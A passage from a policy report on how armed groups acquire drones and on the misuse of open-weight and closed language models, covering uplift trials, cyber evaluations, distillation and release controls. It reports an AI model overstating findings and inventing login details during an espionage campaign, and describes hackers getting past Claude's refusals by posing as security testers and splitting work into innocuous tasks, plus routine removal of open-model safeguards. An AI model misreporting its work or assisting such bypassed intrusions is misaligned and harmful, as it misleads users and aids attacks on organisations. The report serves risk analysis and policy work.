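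The study is weakest on how groups got their drones, because public sources contained very little about this. The best information came from interviews by UN experts and specialist researchers with former fighters and captives. Ties between groups appear to matter. In 2017 the South African authorities arrested a suspected Islamic State operative carrying at least two commercial drones, reportedly for the Allied Democratic Forces, an armed group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fighters near Lake Chad sent Islamic State a photograph of a crashed Cameroonian military drone and received instructions for assembling and using it.

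Other links are mostly inferred. Al-Shabaab has connections to al-Qaida's branch in Yemen, which has used armed drones in attacks, but Morais Figueiredo found no evidence that the branch had supplied Al-Shabaab with drones or taught it to use them. ADF has since reported that Al-Shabaab is working with Yemen's Houthi rebels to develop its own drones.

Armed groups also take drones from their enemies. UN investigators obtained a video of rebels in the Central African Republic with a Mavic 2, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI, which the rebels had allegedly found in a dead soldier's backpack in May 2022. This is diversion in the ordinary sense, although a hobbyist could have bought the same model.

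Morais Figueiredo suggests that governments' own drones encourage the spread of drones to armed groups, which copy their use and capture them when they can. African armed groups tend to use drones where States fly them. This overlap doesn't by itself show that one caused the other, because States send their drones to the places where armed groups are strongest. The captures are better evidence that State drones contribute to the spread.

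### Myanmar and the four enabling factors

Drones have played a much larger part in the civil war in Myanmar, which followed the military coup of February 2021. ACLED, a research group that counts conflict events, recorded more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups at over 600 locations between December 2021 and mid-2025. That is close to 50 a month, compared with about five a month by insurgents across Africa in 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but that would not explain such a large gap.

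*The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), UNIDIR's Myanmar report in the same series, examines which groups used drones in this war, where, against whom, and how the groups made and modified them. It identifies four factors that let the technology spread so quickly.

Groups did not need an arms supplier because they could buy commercial parts, and open-source knowledge, such as public guides, saved them from starting from nothing. Bata and Morais Figueiredo also point to decentralised networks in which groups taught one another. ACLED gives the example of Shar Htoo Waw, an organisation that provides drone units with training and materials. The remaining factor was improvised production, in which small workshops make what they cannot buy. War on the Rocks quotes Richard Horsey of the International Crisis Group as saying that the resistance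 used both adapted commercial drones and home-made fixed-wing aircraft, for reconnaissance as well as strikes.

Together these factors make the supply hard to stop at any one point. If soldiers destroy a workshop, another can open using the same public instructions, and people who learned at the first can teach at the second. None of these factors is specific to AI, but a network that already shares designs could also share a program for tracking vehicles.

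The resistance nevertheless lost its advantage. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) quotes ACLED's judgement that 2025 "appears to be the year that the military may gain a clear advantage". One reason was that the military, with China's support, closed a border gate and blocked deliveries, including dual-use technology, according to an ACLED speaker in ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*. Resistance groups could no longer buy even batteries, and the cost of building a drone rose from $500 to $6,000.

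Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) reports 40 drone strikes by the military and 12 by the People's Defence Forces, part of the resistance, up to 25 February 2026. The blockade was only one cause of this gap. The military had also acquired more drones and was jamming resistance drones, some of which crashed in residential areas.

This is the best evidence in either of UNIDIR's two regions that controls on ordinary parts can work. But the conditions were unusual, because a powerful neighbour was willing to help close the border and the groups depended heavily on what came across it. The success is also an uncomfortable one for non-proliferation, since the blockade helped a military government that had seized power and that attacks civilians from the air. A regulator can't tell from a group's legal status as a "non-State actor" whether cutting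 off its supply of batteries will make people safer.

### Where the supply could be interrupted

In 2022 and 2023, UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research interviewed officials and other experts and sent a questionnaire to all UN member States. Only 21 States provided data on how armed groups acquired drones, so the results are a rough guide. The researchers identified six main pathways, including trafficking and illicit manufacture, and found that commercial purchase was the most important. Advanced military systems remained out of reach for many groups, though some were trying to set up their own production.

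A complete drone usually passes from the maker to a distributor, then to a shop and a buyer. Each seller can ask questions or keep a record, and customs officers can check exports. Parts are harder to control because they have many other uses. A shop that sells a motor or a battery may not know whether it will go into a farm machine, a toy or a weapon. Sellers could still report unusual orders, such as hundreds of identical parts for a new company with no obvious business, but a patient buyer can split an order among several shops.

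Controls also affect the many lawful users of drones, including farmers, relief workers and UN peacekeepers in Africa. After the January 2023 attack, the Central African Republic suspended all drone flights except those of its own army, and this hampered the UN peacekeeping mission there. The government later lifted the ban and required the mission to notify it of flights, which seems more sensible.

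### The 2019 principles and the talks on autonomous weapons

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted 11 Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one of them, States that develop or acquire new weapons of this type should consider the risk that terrorist groups will obtain them. An army might respond by guarding its stocks more closely or by designing weapons that only authorised soldiers can switch on.

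The principle hardly applies to the cases in Africa and Myanmar, because it addresses governments that acquire weapons, and most of these drones were bought as civilian goods. The drones were not autonomous weapons either, and the principles are not binding. A defender could reply that the text does cover one real route. Armed groups already capture drones from soldiers, and if armies replace these with autonomous models, groups will capture some of those too. Building in a lock beforehand is much cheaper than recovering a stolen weapon.

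Defenders also see the principles as a foundation for stronger rules. Blanchard explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that some policymakers value even non-binding texts because these can influence behaviour and prepare the way for law. Others fear that modest steps will use up the chance for serious regulation, and the record so far gives them reason to worry.

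An expert group of governments has led the convention's work on the subject since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 States that they were ready to move towards negotiations. Other governments said that existing law was sufficient. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most States wanted to remove it, partly because the word might exclude weapons that injure people or damage property.

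The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not resolve these disputes. CNA reported a new target of 2028 for a possible accord, which lets the talks continue but postpones the main decision by up to two years. Before the conference, Project Ploughshares had complained that Russia enthusiastically used the veto it has under the consensus rule. Supporters of the rule can answer that a treaty without the major military powers would leave out the countries most likely to build these weapons.

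Even a binding treaty might do little about adapted drones. The five parts of the expert group's draft text cover the description of the weapons, humanitarian law, prohibitions, other ways to comply with that law, and accountability. None is specifically about proliferation to armed groups. Many governments welcomed a separate meeting in New York in May 2025 partly because they could discuss proliferation there. A treaty that kept some autonomous weapons out of national arsenals would leave fewer for armed groups to capture, but it would not prevent anyone from putting tracking software on a camera drone.

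### The missile regime, applied to one small drone

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among 35 countries, which apply shared export guidelines for missiles and drones through their own laws. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over drones that can fly that far with a smaller load.

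The DJI Mavic 2 from the Central African Republic is far below both limits. By the maker's figures, the Pro version weighs about 0.9 kilograms and can fly about 18 kilometres on one battery in still air. The 300-kilometre range limit is almost 17 times that distance, and the 500-kilogram load limit is roughly 550 times the drone's own weight. An exporter could therefore ship a crate of them without approaching the regime's thresholds for complete drones. China, where DJI is based, is also not a member of the regime.

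The regime's defenders could fairly object to this test, because its founders wanted to limit missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. It also still matters for large drones that a State might supply to an armed group. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* observes that drones built to crash into their targets are becoming more like short-range missiles, so those with the longest range may well fall under the regime. If its members lowered the limits far enough to cover a Mavic, they would have to license an enormous trade in camera drones for photographers and surveyors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate export-control group, sets lower thresholds for drones.

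### The counter-terrorism principles

The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee addressed civilian drones more directly at the end of 2023, when it adopted non-binding guiding principles on the use of drones by terrorists. The principles encourage governments to assess the threat, regulate drones and cooperate with industry and one another, while respecting human rights. Unlike the rules on missiles, they cover cheap quadcopters as well as large aircraft.

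But no government has to follow the principles. Resolution 1540 is binding, though it covers drones only as a means of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The principles also depend on officials who can carry them out. Morais Figueiredo found that the incidents in West Africa were concentrated in border regions where State control was weak. A government can pass a good law on drone sales and still have nobody to enforce it in the towns where armed groups buy them.

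The advantage of voluntary principles is that they are quick to agree on and easy to adapt. A country with a large drone industry needs different rules from one that imports almost all its drones. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research list good practices for governments to choose from, covering how groups acquire, arm and fly drones. The list is useful to a ministry that wants to act but doesn't know where to begin, though it will have little effect on a government with other priorities.

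### What manufacturers can do

Geofencing is software that uses a drone's position to keep it out of certain areas, such as airports. In 2017 the manufacturer DJI used it to block flights over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using its drones. Unlike an export licence, geofencing could restrict drones that people had already bought, if the drones received the software update.

A drone's owner can try to remove geofencing or avoid software updates that impose it, and a home-made drone may never have had the restriction. Geofencing also depends on the manufacturer's willingness to keep it. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced them with warnings that pilots can override. The company argued that pilots are responsible for obeying the law, which is reasonable for careless hobbyists but does not stop a determined attacker.

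Manufacturers can also check buyers by asking distributors who their customers are and refusing suspicious orders. This works best against large purchases. It works poorly when an armed group sends five people to buy one drone each, or buys second-hand from resellers, who have little reason to ask questions. It also doesn't stop rebels from taking drones they find in soldiers' backpacks.

Supporters of both measures expect them to raise the cost of acquiring drones and to help investigators trace a recovered drone through its serial number and the seller's records. They don't claim that the measures would stop every group. Their expectations seem right, and Myanmar suggests that cost can matter a great deal. But a single company can't reproduce what happened there, because the groups' supply depended on an entire market and on getting drones across a border.

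A manufacturer could use staged access for its best AI tracking software, but this would help only while armed groups could not get similar software elsewhere. Project Ploughshares says that open-source software, cheap sensors and off-the-shelf drones have already made these capabilities easier to acquire.

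## Malicious use of open-weight language models

UNIDIR has published no findings from its second case study, on malicious uses of language models, so the available evidence comes from its earlier primer and from tests by governments, companies and academics. The tests are much better evidence of what a model can do than of how many people use open-weight models to cause harm.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

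Someone who runs downloaded weights, unlike a customer of a closed model, needs no account, and the developer cannot monitor their use or recall the file.

The British government tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the chance to improve that model's safeguards as people find weaknesses in them.

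According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, removing the refusals that a developer has trained into an open-weight model takes little money or effort. A company that adapts a model to answer its customers' questions may also weaken the safety training by accident, and may not notice because standard tests often miss the change.

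Some open-weight models hardly need altering before they can be misused. UK AISI found that the safeguards on recent ones did little to impede its cyber tests. Licences do little to prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly put to Chinese military use although their licence prohibited it.

UNIDIR's primer points out that attackers can get around the safeguards of closed models too, and that some well-resourced developers of open models keep a degree of oversight.

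Users of the largest open-weight models may still depend on a supplier of computing power. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, places its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At half a byte per weight, such a model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, or the memory of nearly 50 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A small group would probably have to rent computers to run it at a useful speed. The rental company would have a record of the customer, though it might not know what the model was doing. Smaller open-weight models fit on a laptop but are less capable.

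### UNIDIR's list from 2024 and the record since

UNIDIR's primer described three malicious uses: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Its assessments are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models from 2024 and earlier.

The primer reported mixed evidence on biological weapons. An industry study had found that a model could produce expert-level information, though not in every area. Two later evaluations, one of which covered only the planning of an attack, found that models gave little or no advantage over the internet. The primer concluded that models were of limited use for producing biological weapons, but added that they might help a person trained in a neighbouring field or someone trying to work out why an experiment had failed.

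Models could already write simple malware, but it seemed weaker than malware available online. Criminals had also begun to sell their own chatbots, such as WormGPT, which was fine-tuned on examples of malware. The primer left open how much propagandists were using language models, partly because writing false stories by hand was already cheap. According to the primer, adapting an open model could save money in a small campaign, but training one from scratch would be worth the cost only in a campaign with millions of messages.

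The best evidence since then on how people run open models comes from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. For 293 days they studied open-weight models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet, as Dawan Africa (2026) reported. The models ran on Ollama, a tool for running language models on one's own machine. The researchers found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards, according to Carrier Management (2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne described the uses as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

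The study shows that people run altered models outside any developer's control. An exposed computer could also let strangers use a model without buying the hardware. But the figures don't measure how much crime open-weight models have caused. A security researcher may have a good reason to remove safeguards, and the study could have missed the worst users, because a careful criminal would not leave a computer exposed to the internet.

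Altered models are also easy to obtain. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) warned of models, often derived from open ones, that answer virtually any request. Two months later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models yet, but cautioned against treating this as evidence of safety. It seems to be at least weak evidence that the models of that time were safe, but open-weight models have become much more capable since.

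### A laboratory trial of uplift

The most careful public measurement of uplift in a physical laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 to work through five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had no instructor. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a language model.

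The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily have arisen by chance.

So few people finished that the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that novices with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as novices with the internet alone. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, where 1 means no effect. If 10 out of 100 novices completed a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would do so with a language model, but the interval runs from about 7 to 26.

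Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 69 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Assembling DNA went less well because the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense because such skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

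The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices several times better at a typical task of this kind, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to complete the core tasks. Completion rates were lower than that, and they calculated that the trial therefore had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

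It also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a person with some training might get more out of a model than these novices did. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial used closed-weight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a test of an open-weight model of equal ability, whose users can avoid such filters. It does not measure how long open-weight models will take to reach that ability.

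### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months. Its 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

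On the same index, the highest-scoring model in the biology trial was GPT-5, at 150.0, though participants had access to it for only the last two weeks. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, and the index does not measure the quality of laboratory advice. Still, the trial probably gives a fair idea of how much help a novice could have got from an open-weight model in spring 2026, though it is less informative about later models.

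UK AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, but on long simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The institute warned against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these results. In virology, for example, open-weight models could be much further behind or level with closed ones.

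Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ. Barry's October 2026 comparison, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from 3 December 2026, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, as their developers lose access to rented chips and find it harder to distil closed models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't prove that the lag is growing or shrinking. A policymaker could reasonably plan for a lag of three to nine months.

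### A simulated attack as a check on the lag

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, first completed it in April 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, the first open-weight model would complete it between August and November 2026.

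It happened slightly earlier. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model had completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The weights were not yet public, but Moonshot released them soon afterwards (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

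One success in ten attempts is weak evidence that the model is reliable, because even a model with a 3 per cent success rate has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models, the best of which completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. An open-weight model had therefore reached the April milestone about three months later, but in July it was still well short of the leading closed models.

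The simulation is also easier to attack than a well-defended network because it has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was built with a way through. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone gave it network access and directed it to do so.

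The result probably matters more for novices than the biology trial does, because people in that trial had to carry out the models' advice themselves, often badly, whereas Kimi K3 carried out the steps in the simulation itself. But testing a model working alone does not measure uplift, which would require comparing people who have the model with people who have ordinary hacking tools.

Repeated attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which did not get as far. Low prices are one of the main attractions of open-weight models for honest users, and attackers benefit from them too.

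### Testing before release

Developers can't recall a model's weights once they are published, so testing has to happen before release. Testers should also examine a version without the trained refusals, since users can remove them. UNIDIR's primer notes that people find ways to get more capability from a model after its release, so even a thorough test can become outdated.

A voluntary European Union code advises developers of general-purpose models to adopt safety measures before release, whether or not the weights are open. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when publication is safe. One company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released open-weight models within weeks of a similarly capable one from a rival, without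 presenting comparable evaluations.

UK AISI and CAISI published their test results for Kimi K3 four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. Nobody had agreed on what consequences the results should have, and the release went ahead. That decision is debatable, because GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, reached step 11 on average in the same simulation. The fair measure of what the release added is the difference between the two models, and a regulator would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

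Compulsory tests also cost money, which a large company can afford more easily than a university. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) proposes evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities rather than entire models. Under such a rule, a small model for translating weather reports might need hardly any testing. Openness can also improve testing, because independent researchers can examine published weights directly. UK AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to model weights.

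### Tiered release

Under tiered release, the riskier a model is, the fewer people receive its weights. Özcan and colleagues recommend this approach instead of a simple choice between open and closed, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For example, a developer could publish the weights of a weak model, send those of a stronger one only to vetted laboratories, and offer the most dangerous model only through accounts. The developer could also move a model to a more open tier once defenders have had time to prepare, although people disagree about how much such a delay is worth.

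The middle tier is the hardest to maintain. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week. A laboratory that receives weights would need to guard them nearly as well as the developer does. A developer's caution also achieves little if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model.

Vetting disadvantages the people it excludes. An open-weight model lets a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, found that open weights bring less wealthy organisations into AI research and reduce a few large developers' control over the market. Whoever decides which recipients are trustworthy would probably approve famous universities in rich countries more readily than a small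 company in Kenya. Many of the governments that want wider access to AI through the UN would object to that.

The economic benefits of open-weight models are hard to measure, however. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on the subject, and they inferred the likely benefit from research on open science and open-source software. Neither side can yet reliably estimate how much economic benefit would be lost under a restriction or how much harm would be prevented.

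### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for users to extract. Teaching a model to refuse requests leaves that knowledge in place. Someone who wanted to restore the removed knowledge would need suitable data, computing power and some skill.

Moonshot tried filtering the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the training material and practice exercises while keeping general coding skills. On its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent, The Indian Express reported. Nobody had independently verified these results.

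If they are right, filtering helped only a little. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot's customers, including any attackers, got a more capable tool. A model that can write and repair programs has learned much of what an attacker needs, and no filter can remove that knowledge without making the model much worse at programming. Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous material is probably easier to separate from the rest, but Moonshot's test provides no evidence of this.

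Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is lenient, because it allows an open-weight model to become as dangerous as the best closed one. The company also argued that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. An incident in July 2026 gives this argument some support. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's models when they tried to break in, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A filter that makes a model worse at attacking may also make it less useful for securing software against attacks.

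### Duties on hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites. Hugging Face, the main one, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A government could require such a site to ask for a safety assessment before listing a powerful model, or to remove versions advertised for crime. A rule for one site would affect a large share of downloads.

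Users could still exchange files directly or use a site in another country. NTIA reports that some experts are concerned that nobody can trace how published weights spread. A hosting rule would therefore work best on the first day of a release and against people who don't search hard.

Checking every model is also impractical. At ten minutes per model, one person would need about 17 years of working time to check 200,000 models, and ten minutes is not enough to find a hidden ability. The staff also could not always tell a criminal's model from a legitimate one, because a company that studies malware may need a model that doesn't refuse to discuss it. Heavy duties would burden small volunteer-run sites the most, and might leave only one or two large companies distributing open models.

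A narrower duty could cover only the most capable models. Some of the ten most downloaded models that Özcan and colleagues looked at were about 400 times larger than others, and size can serve as a rough first guide to ability. Few developers can afford to train the largest models, so a site would have only a handful of original releases to examine each month. It would have to deal with many more altered copies, since any user can upload one.

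## Misuse, copying and theft of closed models

People can misuse a closed model through an account, copy it by distillation or steal its weights. Developers have described misuse and copying in detail, though outsiders can check few of their numbers. There is much less public evidence about stolen weights.

### An espionage campaign run through an account

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of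 successful intrusions.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

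The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told the New York Times that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

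### Doubts about the model's share of the work

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent covers only the tactical work that came after people had built the framework, the software that gave the model its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part. He thought that without the model the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. The model therefore gave considerable help to people who were already skilled.

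Several researchers doubted even the narrower claim. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen argued that existing scripts could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details believable, including the model's errors and the low number of successful intrusions, but thought the account probably overstated the model's autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks trivial but said the model's role in coordinating them was new.

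In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than anyone else can. The hackers' cover story may partly explain this, although honest security testers can truthfully tell the same story.

The criticism of the published evidence is harder to answer. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. A hospital without an agreement still can't check whether it was a target. Testimony from a victim would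 have settled more than another estimate from Anthropic. Jeremy Kirk, a cyber analyst, wanted to hear from one of the 30 organisations, according to Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American company's model, when doing so was likely to get them caught. She suggested that they wanted publicity. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than any model they could run privately. Open-weight models of that period lagged well behind closed ones in UK AISI's cyber tests.

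The doubts weaken the exact percentage more than the main claim, that a customer got a closed model to do much of the work in real intrusions. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray argued that even defenders unimpressed by current AI hacking would be foolish to assume it won't improve.

### Criminals using the same method

Anthropic says GTG-1002 worked for a State, which puts it outside UNIDIR's focus on non-State actors. Later cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, are closer to that focus. Anthropic found that the method had spread to every class of actor it investigated, including individual criminals and a political activist who used stolen access keys. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the framework, which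 Klein had described as the hardest part of the 2025 campaign.

In one set of cases, the hackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software supplier and took access credentials for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

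The evidence for some of these cases is better than for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators for some of them, and Microsoft separately described a method that Anthropic found in a Russian espionage operation. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were novel or notable, and says they are not typical misuse. They show what some criminals can do with a closed model, but they can't be used to estimate how many have tried.

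### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids others to distil Claude and doesn't sell access to it in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of carrying out such attacks on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic published much higher numbers in September.

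| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
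| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The table covers different periods for different companies, so it doesn't rank them reliably. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. The September count is at least 122 million exchanges higher. Anthropic put the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and at that rate Alibaba would need about six weeks to add that many. The June count was probably incomplete, unless Alibaba kept up its peak rate for most of the summer.

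Others in the United States have made similar claims. Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies regarded distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and believed that China's leaders tacitly encouraged it without directing it.

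The accused companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. Four of the companies did not immediately respond after the September advisory.

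China's commerce ministry responded that the claims were groundless and distillation was a common practice, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, complains that the advisory contained no evidence.

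The ministry has a point about double standards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs. Writers and artists are also suing American developers for training on their work without permission. But the defence that other companies also distil models doesn't address the alleged use of false identities and stolen payment cards. Detailed claims about those have come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and from agencies of the US government, which competes with China's. Neither has released enough data for an outsider to verify the counts.

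### Why a copy may lack the safeguards

A developer protects a closed model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly by running classifiers. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's computers, so a distilled model doesn't inherit them. It may not learn to refuse either, because its training data may contain few refusals. If a company trains a model on a million answers to programming questions, for example, hardly any of them will be refusals.

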